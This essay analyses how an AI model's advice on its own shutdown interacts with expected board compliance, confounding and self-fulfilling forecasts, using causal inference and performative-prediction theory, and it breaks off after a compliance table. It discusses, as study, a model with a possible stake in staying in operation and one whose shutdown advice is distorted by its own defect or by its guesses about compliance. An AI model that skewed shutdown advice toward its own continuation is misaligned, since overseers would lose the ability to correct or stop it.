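# A model's advice on its own shutdown: expected compliance, publication and forecasts that change their outcomes

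## Asking a model whether it should be shut down

A shutdown recommendation is an AI model's answer when the institution operating it asks whether to switch it off. As when managers ask advisers whether to close a plant or withdraw a drug, a good answer depends on a forecast of what would follow from each choice. But the answer can also change what follows, because the institution may act on it, as may users, rivals and regulators if they learn of it. Economists and sociologists were writing about self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts by the mid-twentieth century, and computer scientists now study them under the name of performative prediction. Causal inference, a branch of statistics, provides most of the terms for separating the effects of a shutdown from the effects of recommending one.

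### A laboratory, a model and two losses

Suppose a laboratory has deployed a model, and its board asks the model whether to shut it down. The expected loss is 20 from an orderly shutdown and 30 from continued operation, in arbitrary units that combine money, disruption to users and any harm the model does, so shutting down is better by 10. Even if the model has both figures right, it may answer "continue", because the board's question can be read in more than one way.

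The word "orderly" is needed because "shut down" alone is too vague to have a definite effect. It could mean deleting the model overnight or retiring it over six months. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain that a treatment has a definite effect only if it does not come in several versions, and they give obesity as a classic example of a "treatment" too loosely defined to qualify. Here, an orderly shutdown means that the laboratory gives users notice, moves their work elsewhere, stops running the model and stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

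Four variables describe the situation. R is the recommendation, "shut down" or "continue". D is the decision that the board takes after reading it. Y is the outcome, in this case the loss. B stands for the responses of everyone else: users, rivals, staff, regulators, markets. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the one may directly affect the other. The simplest graph for the laboratory is a chain:

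R → D → Y

The recommendation affects the decision, and the decision affects the loss. Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the assumptions in such a diagram are its missing arrows, because drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, while omitting one rules it out. The chain has no arrow from R straight to Y, so advice that the board reads and ignores has no effect on the loss. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, make the same assumption, which they call full mediation, about software that advises doctors. They assume that an alert can help or harm a patient only through what the doctor then does. The chain also leaves out B, which is reasonable while only the board has seen the answer but much less so after publication, because publication adds arrows.

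### Seeing a shutdown and ordering one

An analyst might use the records of many laboratories that have faced this choice to compare the losses of those that shut their models down with the losses of those that did not. The average loss among the shutdowns is E[Y | D = shut down], the expected value of Y given that D turned out to be "shut down". The board instead needs the average loss that would result if somebody set D to "shut down" from outside, regardless of what the board was inclined to do. Pearl writes this as E[Y | do(D = shut down)]. The 20 and 30 in the example are expectations under do.

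Pearl defines the do-operator as a change to a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and some background factors. To find the effect of do(D = shut down), one replaces the equation for D with the constant "shut down" and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, this removes the arrows into D and keeps the one out of it.

Observing a decision and intervening to set it sometimes give the same expected loss. Write the loss as Y = f(D, u), where D is the decision and u is everything else that affects the loss. Under an intervention that sets D to d, the expected loss is E[f(d, u)]. Among recorded cases in which boards chose d, it is E[f(d, u) | D = d]. These are equal if u is independent of D, that is, if the boards that shut down and the boards that carried on faced the same mix of background conditions. Pearl's derivation needs no assumption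 about the shape of f.

Boards are unlikely to meet that condition, because they shut models down when something looks wrong. Call the severity of the underlying fault U, and suppose that half of all cases are serious and half minor, with these expected losses:

| | Serious fault | Minor fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Continue | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Shutting down is the better choice in both columns. If boards shut down in nine out of ten serious cases and one out of ten minor ones, then nine of every ten recorded shutdowns concern serious faults and one a minor fault, so the average loss is (9 × 35 + 5) / 10 = 32. Of every ten recorded continuations, one concerns a serious fault and nine concern minor ones, so the average loss is (50 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 14. The effects of the two actions, however, are losses of 20 for shutting down and 30 for continuing. A model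 that learned from such records alone would wrongly rank continuing as the better choice.

This is confounding, in which a common cause of the decision and the outcome produces an association between them that isn't an effect of the decision. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme whose more motivated applicants would have found work anyway. On the laboratory's graph, the confounding comes from the path D ← U → Y, which leaves D against the direction of an arrow. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models*, a 2024 paper, treats confounding as a property of paths between a particular treatment and a particular outcome rather than of single variables. If somebody has recorded the severity of each fault, one can correct for it by taking the average loss from shutdown within each column and weighting the columns by how common they are, which gives 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 5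 = 20. If nobody has, more data of the same kind won't help and, as Pearl stresses, the data won't show that there was a problem, so somebody has to know or assume what drives boards to act.

Pearl's d-separation criterion lets us read from the same graph when the recommendation gives no further information about the loss. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path passes through a variable in S that has an arrow leading out of it along the path. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at a variable, and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S. In the chain R → D → Y, the decision D has an arrow to Y, so conditioning on D blocks the only path. Once we know that the board shut the model down, the model's advice gives us no more information about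 the loss.

With the fault U in the graph, this fails because there is a second path, R → D ← U → Y, on which two arrows collide at D. The collision blocks the path unless we condition on D. Suppose that the model cannot tell serious faults from minor ones, and that the board obeys every recommendation to shut down but overrides "continue" only when its own engineers report a serious fault. Shutdowns that follow the advice "shut down" then have an average loss of 20, because they include both serious and minor faults. Shutdowns that follow the advice "continue" have an average loss of 35, even though the action is the same and the advice does no damage of its own, because an override means that the engineers reported a serious fault.

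*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) applies this criterion to forecasts that influence events. The outcome does not depend on the forecast, given the action, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing confounds the action with the outcome. The laboratory has to satisfy both conditions before it can treat the outcome of a shutdown as independent of the model's forecast.

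### Four numbers behind one ranking

When the model puts "shut down" above "continue" or below it, the order could come from any of four comparisons.

- E[Y | D=d] is the average loss where boards took action d. It answers the question "how have things gone where people did this?", and it can differ from the effect of the action because boards act for reasons that also bear on the loss.
- E[Y | do(D=d)] is the value of an action. It answers "what should we do?", and it takes for granted that the action actually happens.
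- E[Y | do(R=r)] is the value of a recommendation. It answers "what will happen if the model tells us this?", and it can differ from the value of the action because the board may do something other than what the model advised.
- E[Y | do(R=r)] with publication answers "what will happen if the model tells everyone this?", and it can differ from the private version because B now responds to the advice as well.

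In the example, the record gives 32 against 14 and the actions 20 against 30. The value of a recommendation needs one more ingredient, the board's behaviour. Say that the board carries out the advice "shut down" four times in five, regardless of how serious the fault is, and otherwise keeps the model running, and that it always follows "continue". The advice "shut down" then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22, and the advice "continue" has one of 30. In general, under the chain,

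E[Y | do(R=r)] = Σ P(D=d | do(R=r)) × E[Y | do(D=d)],

where the sum runs over the actions open to the board. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, who use the same letters R, D and Y for software that advises judges, doctors and hiring managers, split this quantity into two parts: the result if people carried out the recommendation directly, and the gain or loss from the ways in which they depart from it. For the laboratory that is 20 plus 2. Departures need not hurt in general. McLaughlin and Spiess allow the person in charge to have private information, like the engineers' report, which can make an override wiser than the advice.

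So far, the recommendations rank in the same order as the actions, which is hard to avoid with only two actions. If s is the chance that the board shuts the model down after being told to, and c the chance that it does so after being told to continue, then the advice "shut down" has the lower expected loss by 10 × (s − c). The order reverses only if the board is more likely to shut the model down after being told to continue, and McLaughlin and Spiess rule out such reactions by assumption. But real boards have more than two options. A board might begin a shutdown and abandon it halfway, with users already gone and the model still running. This may be worse than either completing the shutdown or never starting it, and a recommendation that makes it likely can have an expected loss above 30.

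Studies of ordinary decision aids provide decent evidence that the value of advice differs in practice from the value of the advised action. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured people alone, the algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. The assisted people did best in only 16. Wang and Baiocchi conclude that tests of an algorithm's own accuracy do not show what happens when it assists a person. None of this work concerns shutdown, and its typical user makes many small decisions, while a board makes one large one. The two values very likely differ for shutdown advice too, but we can't infer from this work by how much.

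*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) treats releasing a prediction as an intervention that can affect the outcome. For example, a lender may charge higher interest to clients whom a model rates as likely to default, which makes default more likely. Similarly, the property company Zillow publishes price estimates that affect what houses sell for. A published recommendation to shut a model down could influence the model's users in a similar way. The forecast behind the recommendation may then have to be a fixed point, which is a forecast that is correct once its own effects are counted.

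### When a ranking is contaminated

Two models can assign the same losses to the actions, 20 to an orderly shutdown and 30 to continuing, and still rank the options differently. One predicts that the board will do as it says, so it ranks shutting down first. The other predicts that the board would abandon a shutdown halfway through, with a loss well above 30, so it ranks continuing first. A board that reads the second ranking as a comparison of actions will conclude that an orderly shutdown is worse than continuing, even though both models assign it the lower loss.

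A ranking offered as a comparison of actions is contaminated if it would change with the model's beliefs about how others will receive its advice, even though the merits of the actions stayed the same. Formally, the ranking is contaminated if its order can change when E[Y | do(D=d)] stays fixed for every d and only the model's beliefs about the board's compliance and about B vary.

Contamination is different from error. A model that wrongly puts the loss from shutdown at 40 gives bad advice, but its ranking is uncontaminated if the mistake has nothing to do with how people will react. A contaminated ranking may still happen to put the better action on top. Whether an answer is contaminated also depends on how the model presents it. "Given what I expect you to do with this, advising you to continue leads to the smaller loss" is an honest report about recommendations. It would become contaminated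 only if the model presented it as a report about actions.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) makes a formal case that an adviser should take its audience into account. In its model, a decision-maker follows the algorithm with some probability and otherwise falls back on an established practice, and the designer picks the recommendations that work best in the resulting mixture. The paper shows that if the designer ignores even rare departures from the algorithm, the mixture can be arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm and the old practice. The argument is sound for a designer who knows how often users comply and cannot change it. The board's position is different, because it controls whether it will follow the advice, which the model is only guessing. Had the board known that the figures were 20 and 30, it might have committed to the shutdown.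 The doubting model's "continue" removes that chance and leaves the laboratory 10 worse off, and the board could not learn this from the one-word answer.

### Why shutdown is a hard case

When a model advises on its own shutdown, the defect that makes continued operation harmful may also distort the advice. Most decision aids don't have this problem, since a defect in a hospital's sepsis alarm, for example, does not make the patient's infection worse. The graph for shutdown advice therefore needs an arrow from U to R, which opens a new back-door path, R ← U → Y. Even a careful record of outcomes after each recommendation would no longer show the recommendations' effect, because the same defect may both change a model's advice and increase the losses it causes. The standard remedy is to set R independently of the model, for instance by replacing its answer with a coin toss before anyone reads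 it. McLaughlin and Spiess discuss randomised recommendations as a way to learn how people respond to advice, but a board would probably not agree to one for a decision of this size. The model may also have a stake in the answer, if training has left it with anything that works like a preference for staying in operation.

The two options also differ in how a mistake can be corrected. If the board keeps the model running, it can ask again next month, and the model can withdraw its advice based on what has happened since. The stored weights make a restart possible after a shutdown, but somebody other than the model has to notice the mistake and propose restarting it.

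The evidence is also one-sided, because only one of the two potential outcomes occurs in each case. Wang and colleagues describe this limitation, known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers get round it by averaging over many patients, but a laboratory has one model of this kind and one decision. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a forecast is correct for actions that can occur once it is published and whether it is correct for actions that cannot, which no outcome will ever test. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a related result by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in whose model a decision-maker sees how good a machine's advice was only after choosing to act. Even a rational decision-maker can then fail to learn how reliable the machine is and keep overruling it indefinitely. The laboratory would get evidence about the model's judgement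 by keeping it running. After a shutdown, the board can compare the forecast of 20 with its actual loss, but it cannot test the forecast of 30.

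## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An accurate forecast is poor evidence of good judgement if it helped cause the outcome. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) gives the classic example. An economist's worthless theory predicts that Smith's bank will collapse. The bank is sound, but its customers hear of the prediction and rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of money. The prediction comes true, but the theory is still worthless. A laboratory could similarly overrate its model's judgement if the model predicted that many users would leave, the prediction became public, and users left because they had read it.

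### What counts as self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He wrote that such a prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and the behaviour then makes it true (quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, 2024). A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts. Medicine has examples of both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict which patients are likely to die. A bad prognosis can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A high score from a model that predicts hospital readmission can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

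Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start. That works for a flat statement such as "the bank will collapse", but not for "there is a 30% chance that the bank will collapse", which is compatible with either result. Philosophers of science took up the problem of definition in the 1960s, and Roger Buck's article "Reflexive Predictions" (1963) treated both kinds of prophecy together. Buck's account required people to believe a prediction and act on it. Romanos's 1973 definition, which Kopec takes as his starting point, required only that the way somebody makes or spreads a prediction helps cause it to come out true or false.

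Kopec treats a prediction as a proposition, which people can spread with or without words. If a school puts a new pupil in the reading group for weak readers, everyone who knows the group's purpose learns what the school expects of the pupil. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that stops taking on customers for a model has published a forecast about that model.

Romanos counts spreading a prediction as a "causal factor" in an event if it is enough, in the circumstances, to bring the event about. Kopec objects that a prediction of a bank's collapse does not fulfil itself if the bank was going to collapse anyway, even if the prediction would have been enough to sink a healthy bank. He therefore calls a prediction strongly reflexive only if spreading it is enough to make it true when it would otherwise have been false, or the reverse.

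Hardly any forecast about society meets that condition, as Kopec shows with an invented election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten tosses favour him, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Smith now needs all ten tosses to win. The announcement has made Jones almost certain to win, yet it isn't strongly reflexive, because there is still a small chance that it makes no difference to the result. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the event. It is weakly self-fulfilling if the probability rises and weakly self-frustrating if it falls.

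This version also applies to forecasts that are probabilities. Let q be the probability of the event if the forecaster stays silent, and f(p) its probability if the forecaster publishes the figure p. A forecast that the event will happen is self-fulfilling if f(p) > q and self-defeating if f(p) < q. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which is about prediction markets, uses "self-fulfilling" in the same sense, to describe how a public price can change behaviour in ways that make the outcome more likely. In an election, the same price can also be self-defeating if it makes the favourite's supporters too confident to vote or motivates the other side. Measuring f is hard because donors, journalists and campaign staff react to polls and debates as well as to prices.

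Computer scientists sometimes use "self-fulfilling" differently. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues apply it to a forecast that equals what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out, that is, to f(p) = p. If q is 0.2 and publishing 0.6 raises the probability to 0.4, the forecast has doubled the chance of the event but is still wrong. If nobody listens to the forecaster, f(p) is 0.2 whatever p is, so a forecast of 0.2 satisfies f(p) = p without having influenced anything. It is clearer to keep "self-fulfilling" for f(p) > q and to call a forecast with f(p) = p a fixed point.

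### An influence that leaves the probability unchanged

Suppose the model publishes a 30% chance that a regulator will investigate the laboratory within a year. Users read this and send complaints, which adds 10 percentage points to the chance. The laboratory's engineers also read it and repair some faults, which subtracts 10 points. Both q and f(0.3) are 0.3. The forecast is reflexive on Romanos's wording, because it is among the causes of whatever the regulator does, but not on Kopec's, because the probability has not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) uses a formal definition under which a model that leaves outcomes unchanged is trivially self-fulfilling.

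Kopec's verdict is adequate if we only want to know whether 30% is accurate, but it is too narrow if we hope to learn from the outcome whether the forecaster's theory is any good. A variation on one of his own examples shows this. Kopec measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst who hypothesizes that A will vote for X predicts that X will win. The first two rows of the table are Kopec's, and the last two change the effect of announcing the prediction.

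| Effect of announcing that X will win | Chance that X wins | Chance if A votes for X | Chance if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B votes for X and C for Y | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| B and C both follow one coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the last two rows, X's chance of winning stays at one half after the announcement, so the announcement isn't even weakly reflexive. But a win for X proves the analyst's hypothesis in the third row and is no evidence for it in the fourth. A board that wants to know whether its model understands the users therefore has to find out how they reacted to the forecast, even if the forecast didn't change how many of them left.

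When a prediction is strongly self-fulfilling, the ratio is always 1, because once the prediction is announced, the event happens whether or not the theory behind it is true. The collapse of Smith's bank is therefore not evidence for the economist's theory. Weakly self-fulfilling predictions can weaken, strengthen or reverse the evidence. In another of Kopec's cases, the ratio falls from 3 to 3/4, so the prediction's success counts against the theory.

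### Morgenstern's argument and the reply of 1954

Twenty years before Merton's essay, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that public economic forecasts must fail. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives his reasoning. If somebody publishes an economic forecast with enough authority and reach, people will act on it and change the outcome. Morgenstern thought that this invalidated the forecast, and that it made forecasts about society different from forecasts about nature.

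An obvious remedy is to allow for the reaction in advance. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to Buck, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe the endless regress that made many people think this was hopeless. The forecaster adjusts the forecast for people's expected reaction, but people then react to the adjusted forecast and falsify it too.

Traffic forecasts are a simple case. Suppose drivers avoid a road in proportion to the published chance of a jam, so that publishing a chance p makes the true chance f(p) = 1 − p. If the service publishes 90%, the true chance is 10%. If it corrects the forecast to 10%, the true chance becomes 90%, and further corrections alternate between the two figures forever. But a forecast of 50% would be correct, because publishing it makes the true chance 50%. Repeated correction can therefore fail to find a correct forecast even when one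 exists.

Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under a mild condition. For a single probability, the condition is that the event's probability is a continuous function f, from [0, 1] to [0, 1], of the published forecast. Some forecast p then satisfies f(p) = p.

The proof uses g(p) = f(p) − p, the error that remains after publication. Since f(p) is always a probability, g(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Because f is continuous, g is too, so by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At that point f(p) = p. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it, a curve drawn from the left side of the unit square to the right must cross or touch the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square.

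With more than two possible outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. There may be several fixed points, but Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one if f is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the difference between any two forecasts by at least some fixed proportion. There can't be two fixed points in that case, because f would leave both unchanged and so wouldn't shrink the difference between them.

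### The price of the two assumptions

The function f is not continuous if somebody acts only when the forecast passes a threshold. Suppose the model forecasts the chance of a serious failure in the coming year, which is 70% if the board keeps the model running and 5% if the board shuts it down. The board will shut it down if the published figure exceeds 50%. The risk after publishing a forecast p, f(p), is then 0.7 for every p up to 0.5 and 0.05 for every p above it, so no forecast is correct. Publishing 70% leads to a shutdown, which lowers the risk to 5%, and publishing 5% keeps the model running at a risk of 70%.

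Thresholds are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A pupil just below the cutoff is much more likely to graduate than one just above it. A downward jump like this can leave no fixed point, meaning no prediction that matches the outcome it produces. Upward jumps alone can't cause this problem, because a function that never decreases has a fixed point however many jumps it has. The problem therefore comes from thresholds that trigger preventive action.

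The board could restore continuity by making its response gradual. For example, its chance of shutting down could rise steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%. The fixed point would then be a forecast of about 47%, at which the board shuts down with a probability of about 35%. That forecast is accurate, but the board has left the choice between a 70% risk and a 5% risk to chance.

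The other assumption is that the forecaster knows f. General knowledge of how people react to forecasts is not enough, because f gives the reaction to every figure the forecaster might publish, including figures nobody has ever published. Each publication shows the forecaster the value of f at only one point, and the curve may shift once people learn that the forecaster is allowing for their reaction. A forecaster who knows a continuous f can find a fixed point by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval at whose ends g has opposite signs. But a laboratory whose model has never published a forecast about its own shutdown has no data points. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the papers of 1954 proved that correct forecasts exist but did not address how to find them efficiently.

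### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so that the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points, and the newspaper could publish any of them and be right. Between them, the sign of the product determines whether the public's reaction raises or lowers the probability. For p between 0.1 and 0.6, one factor is positive and two are negative, so the product is positive and f(p) is below p. For p between 0.6 and 0.9, only one factor is negative, so the product is negative and f(p) is above p.

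Now suppose that the newspaper re-forecasts, each time publishing the probability that resulted from the previous figure.

| Round | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.899 |

Every starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every one above it leads to 0.9. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so nearby forecasts converge to these values. A newspaper that published exactly 0.6 would also be right, but the slope there is 1.225, so any small error would grow over later rounds.

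The bank and its customers are the same in both columns. First guesses ten points apart lead to probabilities of a run eighty points apart, and both final forecasts are accurate. Checking the forecast against events would therefore not show that the newspaper could have made the bank much safer by starting with a lower guess. A real bank might also fail during the first few rounds, which would end the series. The newspaper could avoid that by working through the rounds in private and publishing only the last figure, but it would need to know f to do so.

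Oesterheld and colleagues nonetheless use fixed points as their standard of honesty. If p can be far from f(p), a reader can conclude nothing useful from p. They add that one might want more from a forecast than being a fixed point. In their view, an AI forecaster should ideally not consider how to influence the world at all, or should at least choose good fixed points over bad ones.

### Stable and optimal models

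Economists had worked with fixed points of this kind for decades when Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning with their 2020 paper on performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the economists of the 1950s had in mind one central forecast about the whole economy, while a machine-learning model makes separate predictions about many people, each of which may affect the person it is about. A forecast about a single shutdown is closer to the older case, but the newer work has a theory of what happens when developers keep updating a model on data it has influenced.

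Let θ stand for a model's parameters. Deploying the model results in data with a distribution D(θ), which depends on θ because people respond to the predictions. For each data point z, the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how far off the model's prediction was. This is an error of prediction and has nothing to do with the laboratory's losses of 20 and 30. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

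PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that this model brings about. Developers who retrain a stable model on the latest data get the same model back, so stability is the counterpart of a fixed point. In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, where the forecaster publishes a probability and a strictly proper scoring rule measures the error, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

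Suppose that each month the laboratory's model publishes a forecast p of the share of customers who will leave, and that the share who do leave is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The loss for each customer is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for leaving, 0 for staying), so with enough customers, retraining on the latest month means publishing that month's share as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. The forecasts approach the fixed point, 0.4, which is the stable model's forecast, and the distance to it halves each month.

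The 2020 paper gives general conditions for this kind of convergence. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere. It must also be β-smooth in the data, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most β. Finally, D must be ε-sensitive, so that changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance (the smallest average distance one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other). If εβ/γ < 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

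In the proof, a change in the deployed model shifts the data by at most ε times that change, and the shift in the data moves the best-fitting model by at most β/γ times that shift. Retraining is therefore a contraction when εβ/γ is below 1, and Banach's theorem applies. In the example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so εβ/γ is 0.5, which gives the halving. In the bank run, the slope of f exceeds 1 around 0.6, so the condition fails and more than one stable forecast is possible.

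In the example, the stable and optimal models are different. If the published forecast is p, a share f(p) of customers leave, each with an error of (1 − p)², and the rest stay, each with an error of p². The average error is PR(p) = 0.2 + 0.1p, which is 0.24 at the stable forecast of 0.4. The minimum is 0.2, at p = 0, where the model forecasts that nobody will leave and a fifth of the customers do. This false forecast has a smaller average error because publishing it leads more customers to stay, and customers are easier to predict when most of them do the same thing.

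Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing error. *Learning* fits the model to the data as they are, and *steering* changes the data to make them easier to predict. On the customers who had seen the forecast of 0.4, a forecast of 0 would have an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the stable model. Switching to a forecast of 0 reduces error only because it changes what customers do. Developers who look at data from the stable model will therefore see no reason to replace it, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

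A board that wants to know how many customers will leave should prefer the stable forecast of 0.4, which is correct once published. The optimal forecast of 0 gets the highest expected score but is wrong by 20 points, so rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can encourage dishonest reports. However, 40% of customers leave under the honest forecast and only 20% under the false one, so publishing a forecast can be a bad idea even if it proves correct.

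### Calibration without continuity

Perdomo's 2025 paper answers Morgenstern without assuming continuity, by requiring calibrated forecasts rather than a single correct one. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happens on 30% of the occasions when it publishes a forecast of 30%. The paper uses a stricter condition, multicalibration, which also requires forecasts to be right on average within many subgroups. It proves that such forecasts can always be found efficiently, however abruptly people respond, if the forecaster may randomise and predictions affect only the outcomes, not people's other characteristics.

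The proof relies on algorithms that stay calibrated even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. For each forecast p that it might publish next, one such algorithm, K29, computes a weighted sum of its past errors, with more weight on errors from similar cases with similar forecasts. If the sum is positive at one end of the range and negative at the other, K29 uses bisection to find a p at which the weighted errors cancel. The intermediate value theorem again guarantees that such a p exists, but the continuity it requires now comes from the algorithm's weights instead of the public's response. Drawing at random from the forecasting rules that the algorithm used along the way then gives a single forecaster.

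The algorithm is efficient in the sense that it needs about as many forecasts as ordinary machine learning, which is still a large number. For the simplest test, whether forecasts match outcomes on average, Perdomo's bound at 95% confidence limits the error to about 0.08 after 10,000 forecasts and about 0.79 after 100. These are worst cases, and the algorithm may do much better. But a laboratory gets only one outcome from a decision to shut down a given model, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee about that forecast.

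Even with unlimited data, calibrated forecasts may be undesirable. In Perdomo's example, the probability of the event is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster that randomises evenly between 0.5 and a figure very slightly above it passes every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast. These forecasts keep the event as uncertain as possible and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0 would have reduced the event's probability to 0.01, and its average squared error would also have been 0.01.

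The same construction shows the problem for the board with the 50% threshold. The model could publish exactly 50% nine times in thirteen and slightly more than 50% the other four times. Serious failures would then occur half the time, because the risk is 70% in the first case and 5% in the second, and 9/13 × 70% + 4/13 × 5% = 50%. The forecasts would be calibrated if rounded to 50%, but they would hide what the board needed to know, which is that the risk of continuing is 65 points higher than the risk of shutting down.

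### Results from 2026

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is slightly above 1, just outside the range in which retraining is sure to converge. This makes the problem as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, so it does not affect a forecaster who publishes one probability and knows f, provided f is continuous.

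Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by allowing the developer to randomise over several models. They use an example from the 2020 paper in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecasts alternate endlessly between 0 and 1. Fitting each forecast to the average of all past outcomes instead gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result for algorithms with low regret, meaning that their total error is not much greater than that of the best single model on the same data. A random draw from the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, however the public responds, and the approximation improves with more rounds. The theorem helps to explain why ordinary training methods seldom produce runaway feedback, though stability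 is still only a weak reason to favour a model, as in Perdomo's example.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable mixtures after only a few deployments, which might suit a forecaster who can't run many rounds. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) constructs confidence regions for the stable point, so developers can tell how precisely they have estimated it. Both methods still need data from repeated deployments.

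*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model's performance on people who have seen its predictions carries over to everybody else. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks most accurate where its developers check it. A laboratory would face this problem if it tested its model's forecasts on long-standing customers, who may have adapted to them, and then relied on them to predict how the general public would react. The paper also proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

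## How expected compliance enters a recommendation

Doubts about the board's compliance can reverse the case for advising shutdown only if the board might start a shutdown and fail to finish it. If the board will either complete the shutdown or leave the model running, those doubts can only weaken the case. Suppose that in an unfinished shutdown some users have left, nobody has moved the others' work, and the model is still running with fewer engineers to watch it. Suppose also that the loss from this outcome is 50, compared with 20 for an orderly shutdown and 30 for continuing.

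Let c be the board's compliance, meaning the probability that it carries out the advice "shut down" in full. Otherwise it ends in half-measures, so

E[Y | do(R = shut down)] = 20c + 50(1 − c) = 50 − 30c.

The board always follows the advice "continue", so that advice has an expected loss of 30. Advising shutdown has a lower expected loss only if 50 − 30c is below 30, that is, if c exceeds 2/3.

| Compliance c | Expected loss after "shut down" | Expected loss after "continue" | Better advice |
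|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | shut down |
| 0.8 | 26 | 30 | shut down |
| 2/3 | 30 | 30 | either |
| 0.5 | 35 | 30 | continue |
| 0.2 | 44 | 30 | continue |

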